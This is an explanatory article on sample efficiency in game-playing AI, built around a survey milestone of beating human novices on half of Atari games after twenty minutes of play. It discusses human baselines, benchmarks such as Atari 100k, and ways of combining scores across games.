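# Sample efficiency in game-playing AI and the twenty-minute Atari milestone

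## The twenty-minute milestone and the terms needed to read it

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learning system needs to perform a task to a given standard. Much of the research on it has used video games, especially those for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Scores make progress easy to measure, and a program can play for as long as researchers like. People learn the basics of such games in minutes, but the first program to play dozens of them well, in 2015, had the equivalent of 38 days of non-stop play on each. A year later, a survey of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers turned this gap between people and programs into a forecasting question with a definite threshold, the twenty-minute milestone.

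*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 replied. Each respondent estimated when AI would manage four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32. One task was to "outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games" after practising for just twenty minutes, with "no game specific knowledge" to start from. Thirty-three people answered this item, and their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding within 6.6 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The item appeared almost unchanged in the 2023 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports that round, cites it as a task that implies substantial progress in sample efficiency.

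### What the wording requires

To outperform is to score higher, so an equal score does not meet the Atari milestone. A few lines above the Atari item, AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows a less demanding item from the same questionnaire, which requires playing a randomly selected computer game "about as well as a human novice" after less than ten minutes. The word "after" in the Atari item suggests that the relevant measure is how well the program plays once its twenty minutes are up, not its average score while it was still learning.

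The survey did not define "novice" for its respondents. The term could mean someone who has never used the console or an experienced gamer who is new to the game, and the two would score very differently. The wording also does not specify whether the novice's score comes from a first attempt or from the end of the same twenty minutes.

The phrase "50% of Atari games" does not specify which games. Companies released more than 500 games for the console, and researchers have tested programs on various selections of about fifty. Whichever list is used, only the number of games won counts. A program that wins half the games can fail completely at the rest and still pass, but a very high score in one game cannot make up for a narrow loss in another.

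The twenty minutes are game time, measured at the speed a person would play, and include only play during training. The wording omits "per game", but the survey's accompanying comparison is in hours spent on each game separately, so the limit most naturally applies to each game. The limit is tight, since even Atari 100k, the benchmark that researchers later adopted for fast learning, allows just under two hours.

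The ban on game-specific knowledge is narrower than it may look. It rules out telling the program that the white blocks are safe or that the fish are worth points, but it does not clearly rule out general knowledge, such as the fact that objects keep moving when nothing stops them, or skill acquired on other games. The sibling item explicitly allows training on other games. The Atari item doesn't mention it, so a strict reader and a lenient one could disagree about whether the same result qualifies.

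Every task on the list counts as feasible if one of the labs with the most money and equipment could do it in less than a year if it chose to, according to the definition reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The milestone could therefore be met without a demonstration, so the lack of a published result is only weak evidence that it remains unmet. The definition also lets a program use as much computing as a leading lab can afford, provided that it plays for only twenty minutes.

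### Learning a game from its score

Nearly all of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes a good example in detail, the 1983 game Frostbite. The player steers a small figure who must build an igloo before time runs out by jumping on ice floes that drift left and right. Each jump onto a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Fish give extra points, while the water, the snow geese and the polar bears are deadly. Once the igloo is complete, the figure must return to it and go inside.

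The learning program, called the agent, starts with none of this. It receives the screen as a grid of coloured dots, 160 wide and 210 high. Each image is called a frame, and the console produces 60 frames a second. The agent chooses an action, which is one of 18 joystick inputs (nine stick positions, each with or without the button pressed). It usually holds that action for four frames before choosing again. Each choice is called a step, so a second of play contains 15 steps. Twenty minutes of play is therefore 72,000 frames, or 18,000 steps.

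After each step the agent also receives a reward, normally the number of points it has just gained. One run of the game, from the start to "game over", is an episode. The agent keeps what it has learned when the next episode begins. No one corrects its moves, so if it falls into the water, it has to work out from many such episodes which of its earlier choices caused the fall.

How hard this is depends largely on how the game awards points. Frostbite awards them immediately for each white floe the agent lands on, so an agent that simply chases points will end up building an igloo. Lake and colleagues note that without those small rewards, the agent would have to move at random until it happened to finish an igloo. Some Atari games lack such frequent rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, keys and traps, points are so rare that early agents learned almost nothing, and people beat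 them easily.

Agents play these games through the Arcade Learning Environment, free software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) describe in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. They built it around an existing emulator, a program that imitates the old console on a modern computer. The software passes the screen to the agent and the agent's action to the game. It also tracks the score and whether the game has ended, so the agent can interact with every game in the same way.

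Bellemare and colleagues built the software because they wanted to test general competence and thought that researchers were testing it badly. A program tuned to a handful of home-made problems may owe its success to the tuning. They wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble practical problems, and made by someone other than the experimenter. Commercial games were suitable because their designers had made them for people to play, not for testing agents. Bellemare and colleagues also proposed adjusting a method on a few games and then testing it on games it had never seen. They used five games for the adjusting and fifty for the test. One of their methods did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the fifty.

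The software can also save a game in mid-play and return to that point, which no human player can do. Bellemare and colleagues used this to build search programs that tried out moves inside the emulator before committing to one, taking roughly fifteen seconds of computing per decision. In the game Asterix, one of these programs scored 290,700, compared with 987 for their best learning agent and 620 for a beginner. The search program did no training, but it should not count as meeting the twenty-minute limit. It had a perfect working copy of the game to consult, which is highly game-specific knowledge, and it played through far more frames inside that copy than in its official game.

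### Sample efficiency and its neighbours

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines an algorithm's sample efficiency on a task as 1/S, where S is the number of samples, here frames of play, that it needs to reach a given score. An algorithm that reaches the score in 5 million frames is twice as efficient as one that takes 10 million. Dorner prefers this to comparing scores after a fixed number of frames, because the number of frames directly measures experience, while doubling the score need not mean doubling the skill.

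In these terms, the milestone sets the score at the novice's level and requires S to be at most 72,000 frames on at least half of the games. The choice of score matters because an algorithm's efficiency depends on it, even within one game. Lake and colleagues give figures for a 2016 agent learning Frostbite, as percentages of a professional games tester's score. The agent reached less than 3.5% after two hours of play, 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours, while random play earns about 1.5%. Its measured efficiency is therefore about twice as high if the required score is 19% rather than 46%.

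Three other quantities are easy to mistake for this one. One is computation, the amount of calculation learning takes. An agent can store its frames and study each one many times, which takes more computation but no more play. The 2015 agent reused each frame about eight times on average, and it could have done so eighty times without playing any longer.

Wall-clock time is how long the experimenters wait. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console, so twenty minutes of play can take twelve seconds, although learning from it may take hours or days. Dorner's figures show that an agent can train in less time while using more experience. The 2015 agent took nine and a half days to get through 200 million frames. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, got through 20 billion in twelve hours, a hundred times the experience in a nineteenth of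 the time.

Final performance is the score an agent reaches when its play is not limited. For some years, most headlines were about this score. By Dorner's count, the most ambitious projects went from training on 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or more than 47 years of continuous play. Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress in top scores over the period to this growth, and the rest to better algorithms and more computing. That split is an estimate from a small number of results, but it is enough to show that a record score alone is little evidence of how fast an agent learns.

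The distinction matters outside a simulator, though it can seem academic inside one, where another billion frames are easy to generate. A robot that learns by doing collects its samples in real time, wears out, and breaks things. Dorner therefore treats sample efficiency as a better guide than game scores to where reinforcement learning might be economically worthwhile.

### The agent that prompted the question

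The 2015 agent was the deep Q-network, or DQN, also from DeepMind. It combined a neural network, which took the screen as input, with an older learning rule that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each available action. The agent then favours the action with the highest estimate. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) stressed that DQN was given only the pixels, the list of actions and the score. Its designers used the same network layout and settings for all 49 games, though they trained a fresh copy on each. DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball would go through and knock out bricks from behind.

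According to the survey's note to respondents, DQN outperformed professional testers on 47% of games and "used hundreds of hours of play to train". The 47% is 23 of 49 games. Lake and colleagues report that DQN reached human level on 29, probably by the looser threshold that Kumaran and Hassabis describe, 75% of the professional's score. For the training time, the survey cited Lake and colleagues, who calculated that 200 million frames are about 924 hours of play. The professional DQN was compared with had practised each game for about two hours.

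The milestone is similar to DQN's result but allows far less play. The share of games rises only slightly, from 47% to 50%, and the human to beat is a novice instead of a professional, while the amount of play falls by a factor of nearly 2,800. DQN had already reached roughly this standard, so the open question was how quickly a program could do it.

Grace and colleagues do not explain why they chose twenty minutes. The figure may come from an informal trial of Frostbite by two members of Lake's team. DQN had reached less than a tenth of the professional's score on that game after 924 hours of play. The two researchers watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then matched or passed the professional's average within fifteen to twenty minutes of practice on an emulator. Both were arguing for a thesis that the result supported, and the video had given them a head start.

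Within about a year, refined versions of DQN had superseded it, reaching 83% and then 96% of the professional's score at Frostbite, still with very long training. A reviewer's objection to Lake and colleagues' comparison is still relevant. The reviewer pointed out that a person who sits down at Frostbite has spent years dealing with moving objects, dangers and goals, while DQN starts from nothing, so the two are not really doing the same task. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, because people never start from scratch and a machine will need rich prior knowledge of its own to learn as fast as they do.

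## Choosing the human novice to compare against

Most claims that a program plays Atari games at "human level" compare it with one person, the professional games tester whose scores DeepMind set beside DQN's in 2015. Later researchers disagree about how good that person was. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, treat the tester as an expert. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, uses the same scores as the human average, and Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call them a beginner's. The twenty-minute milestone requires a comparison with a novice. Few researchers have measured novices, so the comparison depends heavily on how well the tester's scores approximate a novice's.

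### The professional tester

Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, quotes the test conditions from DeepMind's paper. The human tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and DeepMind averaged the scores. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at the console's normal 60 frames a second and without sound, and could not pause, save or reload. Some second-hand accounts get these details wrong. Lake and colleagues give 30 sessions instead of 20, and Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, write that the episodes lasted over five minutes instead of at most five.

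The time limit strongly affects scores. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that most later papers let agents play for up to thirty minutes per episode. In games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a trained agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. An agent no better than the tester could therefore score six times as much just by playing for thirty minutes instead of five.

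Published human reference scores also differ. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) lists human scores from several papers for 20 games, including the tester's averages and a second set of averages published a year later. The two sets agree closely on most games, but their averages for the submarine game Seaquest are 20,182 and 42,055, and those for the racing game Enduro are 310 and 861. An agent that scores 30,000 at Seaquest is therefore well above human level by one set and well below it by the other.

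Whichever set one uses, the tester was not a novice. Two hours of practice is six times what the milestone allows. The tester played games for a living and, as Lake and colleagues remark, had probably played some of these before. In a separate survey question, Grace and colleagues asked when AI will outperform "professional game testers" on all Atari games, so "tester" and "novice" refer to different people in the survey.

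The tester was not an outstanding player either. Grace, who led the survey, looked into this in 2020, when DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual set. She doubted that the testers were top-level players, because DeepMind's paper did not describe them that way and she quickly found higher scores online for a few games. She said the short playing time might explain some of the difference.

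The gap between such a tester and a novice varies from game to game. At Asterix, Bellemare and colleagues recorded a score of 620 for their beginner, while the tester averaged 8,503. At Frostbite, the gap closes within minutes.

### First-time players in their first fifteen minutes

The evidence for Frostbite comes from a short symposium paper by Tsividis and colleagues, which is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of the milestone's novice. Two of them, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, had also written the earlier article with Lake. The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each player was given one game they had not played before and had to play it for at least 15 minutes. Players earned $2, plus up to $2 more depending on their total points, which gave them some reason to try. The researchers told them only which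 keys worked (the arrows and the space bar).

Seventy-one people played Frostbite, 18 played Venture, 19 played Amidar and 19 played Stargunner. The researchers deliberately chose two games in which people did better than a fully trained Double DQN, a refined version of DQN (Frostbite and Venture), and two in which they did worse (Amidar and Stargunner). The four games are therefore not a random sample, and a result on three of them is weak evidence of what would happen on three quarters of all Atari games.

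The players scored above random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes they had reached the tester's level on Frostbite, Venture and Stargunner, and had made good progress toward it on Amidar. In all four games they took only a few minutes to pass Double DQN's score after 115 hours of play, and in Frostbite and Venture they also passed its 920-hour score. Tsividis and colleagues concede that the comparison with the agent's early scores is unfair, because adults already have a working visual system and the agent has to build one.

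These learning curves make people look better than they were because each point shows the highest score a player had obtained so far. A best score never falls, and it tends to rise with more attempts even if the player learns nothing. The tester's score, by contrast, was an average, and researchers usually report an agent's average over many episodes. The paper doesn't give the share of players who got to the tester's level, so "reached" may describe a typical player or only the better ones.

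Lake and colleagues list the individual scores from the Frostbite trial by two of their team, which gives an idea of how much the choice between best and average score matters. Tomer Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes of play, 3,510 after ten and 7,810 after fifteen. His best score is 80% above the tester's average of 4,335, but the average of his three scores is only 14% above it. That average includes his early attempts, so it understates how well he played by the end. Three sessions by one person prove little about novices in general, but they show that using the best score instead of the average can turn a small lead into a large one.

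Tsividis and colleagues then varied what new players knew before they started Frostbite, with a separate group for each condition. They compared average scores on the first episode, which is a cleaner measure because every player has exactly one. The 71 ordinary players averaged 356 points, about 8% of the tester's score. Another 63 people played a version in which the birds, fish, crabs and clams were blurred into generic shapes. They averaged 417 points, a difference well within what chance would produce.

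Information about the rules had a much larger effect. Seventy-two people read the game's original instruction manual and answered a short questionnaire to check that they understood it. They averaged 1,848 on their first episode, five times the ordinary score. Another 72 watched 1 minute and 26 seconds of a recorded episode by an earlier player, which was better than average but not exceptional, and averaged 1,144. Ordinary players needed about five minutes of play to reach around 1,000 points, so the manual or the video was worth at least that much practice.

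The researchers wanted to know how people learn so fast. They took the manual's success as a hint that players build a mental model of the game, because people who have only read about it have no one's moves to copy. The same results matter for setting a baseline, because novices differ in what they have seen or read before they play. Someone who bought Frostbite in 1983 got the manual in the box, and someone who tries it today may well look up a video first. Both are novices in the ordinary sense, but they would set a baseline three to five times higher than someone told only which keys to press.

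### Larger collections of amateur scores

A bigger sample of ordinary players would help, and Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) collected one in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*. They put five games on a website, let anyone play, and recorded 2,367 episodes, or about 45 hours. The average episode lasted just over a minute, which fits a crowd of mostly inexperienced players. Scores ranged from 5 to 3,355 at Space Invaders, from 10 to 29,311 at Ms. Pac-Man, and from 100 to 27,900 at Montezuma's Revenge. The professional tester averaged 1,652, 15,693 and 4,367 at these games, so the best visitors did far better.

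The paper gives only these extremes for each game, not the average, although the recordings are public and anyone could calculate one. That average would not represent novices, however, because the site was open to both new and experienced players. Kurin and colleagues label some episodes "novice", but they mean the lower half of all scores, which would include an experienced player's bad games and exclude a newcomer's good ones. They also deleted every game that ended with a score of zero, to exclude visitors who had opened the page and left. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are scarce, this must also have removed real beginners who failed to score.

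Blüml and colleagues came closer to the milestone's timing. They recruited about 130 English-speaking adults, aged 18 to 73, through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and assigned each to one of 15 games. People practised for 10 to 15 minutes and then played for another 15 minutes that counted. The researchers then altered the game to see whether people could cope, so the main results are changes in score between the two versions, not the scores themselves. The researchers chose not to recruit professional gamers, but participants may still have played Pong or Space Invaders before. Some games had as few as eight players, so their average scores would be rough.

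The word "novice" can also cover much stronger players. Zhang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of four people playing 20 games and described them as amateurs who were familiar with the games. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020), which reuses the recordings, calls the same four people "novices who were familiar with the game environment". They averaged about 31,700 points at Frostbite in 15-minute trials, seven times the tester's score.

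Familiarity explains only part of the higher scores. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key, and holding a key down ran it at 20 frames a second, a third of normal speed. People take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to what they see. At normal speed that is about 17 frames, long enough to lose the ball in Breakout, and slowing the game removes most of that handicap. The players had no more of the game to score in than the tester did, because 15 minutes at 20 frames a second is at most 18,000 frames, equal to the tester's limit of five minutes at normal speed. The higher scores therefore come from having more time to think and from knowing the game, and neither belongs in a novice baseline for a contest at normal speed.

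Frostbite is the game with the most complete range of human scores.

| Who played Frostbite | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First-time players (Tsividis and colleagues) | Average first episode, told only the keys | 356 |
| First-time players (Tsividis and colleagues) | Average first episode, after a short video | 1,144 |
| First-time players (Tsividis and colleagues) | Average first episode, after reading the manual | 1,848 |
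| Two researchers (Lake and colleagues) | One session each, after a video and about 5 minutes of play | 3,520 and 4,060 |
| DeepMind's professional tester | Average after about 2 hours of practice | 4,335 |
| The same two researchers (Lake and colleagues) | One session each, after 15 to 20 minutes of play | 7,810 and 6,710 |
| Practised amateurs (Zhang and colleagues) | Average of 15-minute trials, slowed game | about 31,700 |
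| World record holder | Best score on record in 2019 | 418,340 |

A typical newcomer to Frostbite scores a few hundred points on the first attempt and about 1,000 after five minutes. Within fifteen minutes, their best score may be around the tester's 4,335. For most other games, the published figures are averages of practised players or the best scores from mixed groups, so any estimate of a newcomer's score based on them would be a guess.

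Human scores vary so widely that the choice of baseline can determine whether an agent counts as better than a human. Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combined six improvements to DQN, scored 9,591 in Frostbite after very long training. That is more than twice the tester's score, under a third of what the practised amateurs scored in slow motion, and about 2% of the world record. In some games the human scores are closer together. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the tester averaged 29.6 and the world record is 34.

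### The case for world records

Toromanoff and colleagues would use the bottom row of that table. They argue that developers tested Go and StarCraft programs against leading professionals, and that nobody would have called a program superhuman for beating someone with two hours of practice. They therefore collected the world records for 58 Atari games from Twin Galaxies, which verifies video game scores. On the usual scale, where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%. Rainbow's median was around 200% on that scale but 4.2% when measured against the records, and it beat the record in two games.

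Fan extended the list of records to all 57 games of the usual set and argued that an agent should count as superhuman only if it surpasses people in learning efficiency as well as in final score. He observed that some leading agents had trained on 100 billion frames, nearly 53 years of continuous play, and that no record holder can have practised for that long, since the games were not yet that old. He proposed that agents aim for top scores within 200 million frames, which is as much play as DQN had and thousands of times as much as the milestone allows.

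This criticism of the word "superhuman" is hard to answer, but the word isn't part of the milestone, and records are the wrong measure for the milestone's purpose. A record shows what the most dedicated player could do after unlimited practice. The tester reached about 1% of the Frostbite record, and new players reached less than 0.1% on their first attempt. Everyone who has played for only twenty minutes falls far short of a record, so records can't separate fast learners from slow ones.

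Records also depend on endurance and reflexes, which are separate from understanding the game. Toromanoff and colleagues say that many records took several hours of unbroken play, which is why they removed the time limit for agents. In Zhang and colleagues' study, four amateurs, all university volunteers, played in slow motion in sessions of up to two hours. They beat the world record in six of the 20 games, including Frostbite, where one of them scored 453,880 points, and equalled it in two more. The versions of the games may have differed slightly, but the volunteers were probably no better players than the record holders and had more time to decide.

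### A baseline that others could repeat

A usable novice baseline would start from Tsividis and colleagues' recruitment method. The players should be adults from the general public who say they have never played the game or a close copy of it, and their pay should depend partly on their score. Researchers need not exclude gamers, since the survey item does not, but they should ask how much people play and publish the answers. A sample of students who play shooting games every evening would produce a different baseline from a sample with the age range in Blüml and colleagues' study.

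Before playing, players should be told only which keys work. They should not read the manual, because it contains game-specific knowledge that the agent is not allowed under the milestone, and reading it multiplied first scores at Frostbite by five. The game should run at its normal 60 frames a second, and the clock should count only the time spent playing.

The novice should practice for twenty minutes, the same as the agent, because a milestone about learning speed makes more sense if both have had the same time to learn. The survey's wording also permits using the novice's first attempts, but the bar would then be very low. At Frostbite, an agent would need only 357 points. Recording first-episode scores takes no extra work, however, and publishing them would let readers apply the more lenient standard.

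Researchers can switch off an agent's learning after practice and then test it, but a person keeps learning during the test. The 15-minute test that Blüml and colleagues used would nearly double a novice's experience. People also tire, and most of the participants in that study scored slightly worse at Ms. Pac-Man in the test than in practice, which the researchers attributed partly to fatigue. A test of five to ten minutes, with the same limit on episode length for the person and the agent, is a reasonable compromise.

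Each person's score should be the average of their episodes in that test, never their best episode. Blüml and colleagues average the middle half of each participant's episodes so that one unusually good or bad episode doesn't dominate, though a test this short may contain too few episodes for that. When scores are averaged across people, a few talented players can also pull the result up. In the ordinary Frostbite group, the published margin of error implies that individual first scores had a standard deviation of about 800 points around a mean of 356. Since scores can't fall below zero, this means that most people scored below the mean. The median player represents a typical novice better, and researchers could report the mean beside it.

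The same figures show how many people such a study needs. With 71 players, the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary group ran from 167 to 545, or about 53% either side of the mean. The figure was about 40% for the groups that had read the manual or watched the video. Halving the interval takes four times as many people, so a group of 18, as in Venture, would give an interval twice as wide as a group of 71 with the same spread of scores. Around 70 players per game is a sensible start. The milestone counts only wins and losses, so researchers could save larger samples for games where the agent and the novices finish close together. Tsividis and colleagues paid at most $4 per player. At that rate, 70 players on each of 50 games would cost $14,000, and a longer session at better pay would still be cheap compared with the computing that many agents need.

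Where nobody has collected such data, the tester's average has to serve. First-time players matched it only in their best games on Frostbite, Venture and Stargunner, and they fell short of it on Amidar, so an agent that beats the tester under the same time limit has very probably beaten the typical novice too. A loss to the tester is less informative, because the agent may still have beaten the novice. This could be true even of a heavy loss at a game like Asterix, where the tester scored almost fourteen times as much as a beginner.

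## Counting experience and combining scores across games

The milestone's threshold is a novice's score. To decide whether an agent has reached it, researchers also have to count how long the agent has played and combine its scores on dozens of different games into a single result. They do both in several ways, and some of the differences are large enough to change the conclusion.

### Frames, steps and minutes

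The milestone's twenty minutes come to 72,000 frames, or 18,000 decisions. Atari 100k allows 100,000 decisions on each game, which is 400,000 frames or 1 hour and 51 minutes. The milestone therefore allows 18% of the benchmark's budget, so an agent that has used its whole Atari 100k allowance has played too long to qualify.

Some researchers use "step" to mean a decision, and others use it to mean a frame. *MuDreamer* (2024), for instance, counts frames when it labels its Atari 100k results "400K environment steps". An agent that learned a game in "72,000 steps" has played for twenty minutes if those steps are frames and for eighty minutes if they are decisions.

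The count covers all play that the agent learns from, including the random moves most agents make at the start. The milestone's rules treat practice inside a simulator that the agent has built for itself as computation, not experience, because the agent isn't playing the real game. The first agent tested on Atari 100k made about 100,000 decisions in each real game and 15.2 million in its simulation of that game.

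### How Atari 100k got its 26 games

That agent was SimPLe, from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019). It was built to learn from predicted video of the game. Few researchers had tested agents on less than two hours of play, so Kaiser and colleagues had to retune Rainbow for comparison.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* describes its 26 games as ones that existing methods could solve. According to a footnote, these were the games in which either SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play after 100,000 steps. This rule is reasonable for comparing two learning methods, since a game in which neither beats random play can't show which is better. But it makes the games less suitable for judging the milestone, because it excludes those on which fast learning had already failed. Montezuma's Revenge is missing, for example, though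 *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) still uses it as one of ten games to test hard exploration and long-term planning.

The usual full set has 57 Atari games, so an agent needs 29 wins to beat novices on at least half of them. An agent that won on all 26 games of Atari 100k and lost on all the others would still be three wins short. This case is extreme, since an agent that good would surely win some of those games too, but it shows that 13 wins out of 26 can't simply be treated as winning half of all Atari games.

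A small set of games can represent the full set if it is chosen for that purpose. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023) collected published results for 62 algorithms and searched for the five games that best predicted an algorithm's median score on the full set. They selected Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Scores on these five usually predicted the median to within 10%. By contrast, the seven games in an early DQN paper predicted it less well than Zaxxon did alone, and Surround had almost no predictive value. These correlations come from past algorithms and may not hold for agents that have played for only twenty minutes.

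### Two ways to read a learning curve

A learning curve plots an agent's score against how long it has played. Researchers can compare two agents by checking which scores higher after the same amount of play, or which reaches a given score with less play. Dorner prefers the second method.

Kaiser and colleagues took SimPLe's score after 100,000 steps and counted how many steps other agents needed to match it. Rainbow needed at least twice as many on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway. PPO, another standard learning method, needed about 10 million steps on some games. They also compared scores after a fixed number of steps, and SimPLe was generally ahead even of agents that had played twice as long.

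Fixing a score and measuring how much play an agent needs to reach it gives a result that is easy to interpret, but if the agent's curve levels off below that score, researchers have no number to put into an average. Fixing the amount of play and comparing scores always gives a number. Both methods depend on how well the other agent has been set up. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers later tuned Rainbow for small amounts of play and matched SimPLe, with each agent ahead on 13 games. Much of SimPLe's early advantage had come from comparing it with an agent designed for long training.

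The milestone fixes both the amount of experience and the score to beat, since it requires the agent to be above the novice's score at 72,000 frames, or twenty minutes of play. Reaching that score earlier is not always enough, because the agent's performance can decline again. An agent that passes the novice after ten minutes but has fallen behind by twenty does not outperform the novice "after" twenty minutes.

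SimPLe's results show how much can change between twenty minutes and two hours of play. Kaiser and colleagues call its results poor after 20,000 steps, or about 22 minutes. After 50,000 steps, or 56 minutes, they were almost as good as after 100,000. SimPLe therefore did most of its learning just after the milestone's time limit, and its Atari 100k score would have been a bad guide to its score at twenty minutes. But its designers had designed it to perform best after 100,000 steps, so a version designed for 18,000 might have done better at that point than these early results suggest.

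### Putting different games on one scale

A score of 20 is excellent at Pong and worthless at Road Runner, so researchers convert raw points into a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The formula assigns 0 to random play and 1 to the human reference. The reference is nearly always DeepMind's professional tester, so 1 is not necessarily the level of a novice. In Frostbite, random play earns 65 points and the tester averaged 4,335, so a typical newcomer's first episode of 356 points has a normalized score of 0.07. Where novice scores exist, they can replace the tester's in the formula, which makes 1 the threshold for the milestone. The random score affects how far an agent's score is from 1, but not whether it is above or below 1.

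High values on this scale are much easier to reach in some games than in others. In Boxing, the tester scored only 12 points more than random play and the maximum is 100, so a perfect agent gets 8.3 on the scale. In Private Eye, the tester scored 69,571 points, so an agent that scores 100 points gets 0.001.

The scores below, from five games, show how this affects an average. They are the original published results after 100,000 steps for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game, as listed in *HarmonyDream* (2023).

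| Game | Random play | Tester | DreamerV3 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 959 | 0.11 |
| Amidar | 6 | 1,720 | 139 | 0.08 |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 706 | 0.93 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 932 | 0.09 |
| Boxing | 0 | 12 | 78 | 6.50 |

The agent beats the human professional tester at one game out of five, and the median of the last column is 0.11. The mean is 1.54, which, taken alone, could be misread as showing that the agent is about 50% better than the tester. Boxing alone contributes 1.3 to the mean, so the mean would exceed 1 even if the agent had played the other four games at random.

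The same agent does far better with enough play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the 2023 paper that introduced DreamerV3, reports the agent's scores after 200 million frames, which is 500 times as much experience. At that point the agent beats the tester at all five games, with 10,977 points at Alien and 441,763 at Asterix.

### What each summary measures

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined the usual ways of summarising such results and recommended alternatives. Researchers normally train an agent from scratch several times on each game, and each run produces one normalised score.

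Researchers calculate the mean by averaging the runs on each game and then averaging across games. One or two games can dominate it, as in the example. The median is the middle value of the per-game averages. Extreme scores don't affect it, but most other changes in scores don't either, so an agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing its median.

Agarwal and colleagues favour the interquartile mean, or IQM, as a compromise. It pools the scores from all runs of all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs on each of 26 games, the IQM averages about 65 of the 130 scores. In the five-game example, which has one score per game, dropping the top and bottom scores leaves an IQM of 0.37.

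The optimality gap measures how far an agent falls short of human level, averaged across games. A score of 0.3 is a shortfall of 0.7, and any score of 1 or more counts as no shortfall, so a high score at Boxing can't make up for a low one at Alien. A smaller gap is better. In the example, the gap is 0.56.

A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that scored higher. It starts near 100% on the left and falls towards zero on the right. It crosses 50% at the median of the pooled runs, and if no score is negative, the area under it is the mean. Its height at a score of 1 is the share of runs that beat the human reference. A curve based on each game's average score shows the share of games instead, and its height at 1 is the figure needed to judge the milestone, provided that the reference is a novice.

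### Half of the games means the median

If an agent beats the human at more than half of the games, the middle game is one of its wins, so its median score is above 1. The milestone therefore depends on the median, not the mean. The match is slightly inexact when the number of games is even, because the median is then the average of the two middle scores. On Atari 100k, a median above 1 guarantees at least 13 wins out of 26. An agent with exactly 13 wins has also won half the games, but its median could be below 1 if its 14th-best score is very low.

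*From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the summaries can diverge. It compares several agents that learn a model of the game, including the team's own EASimulus, with the tester after the full 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap | Games above the tester, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 12 |
| DIAMOND | 1.46 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 11 |
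| DreamerV3 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Simulus | 1.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 12 |
| EASimulus | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 12 |

All five agents have a mean score above 1, but none beats the tester at half of the games. Nearly half of EASimulus's total comes from Breakout, Boxing and Krull. Peng and colleagues call its IQM of 1.004 superhuman, and it is the first agent of its type to reach that level, but it is one game short of beating the tester at half of them. Its highest scores among the games it lost were 0.85 in Kung Fu Master and 0.69 in Bank Heist.

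REM and EASimulus beat the tester at the same number of games, so they are equally close to half, but REM does much worse at the rest and its median is little more than a third as high. DreamerV3 has the third-highest median and the fewest wins. Counting wins is therefore the better way to judge the milestone, and the median and the IQM are useful only for seeing how large the margin is.

### How many runs are enough

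Two runs of the same agent on the same game can end with very different scores. Each starts from different random settings, usually fixed by a number called a seed, and a lucky discovery in the first few minutes can affect the rest of the run. Agarwal and colleagues found that most Atari 100k papers relied on three or five runs per game. They trained five well-known agents 100 times each on every game, then drew small samples of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

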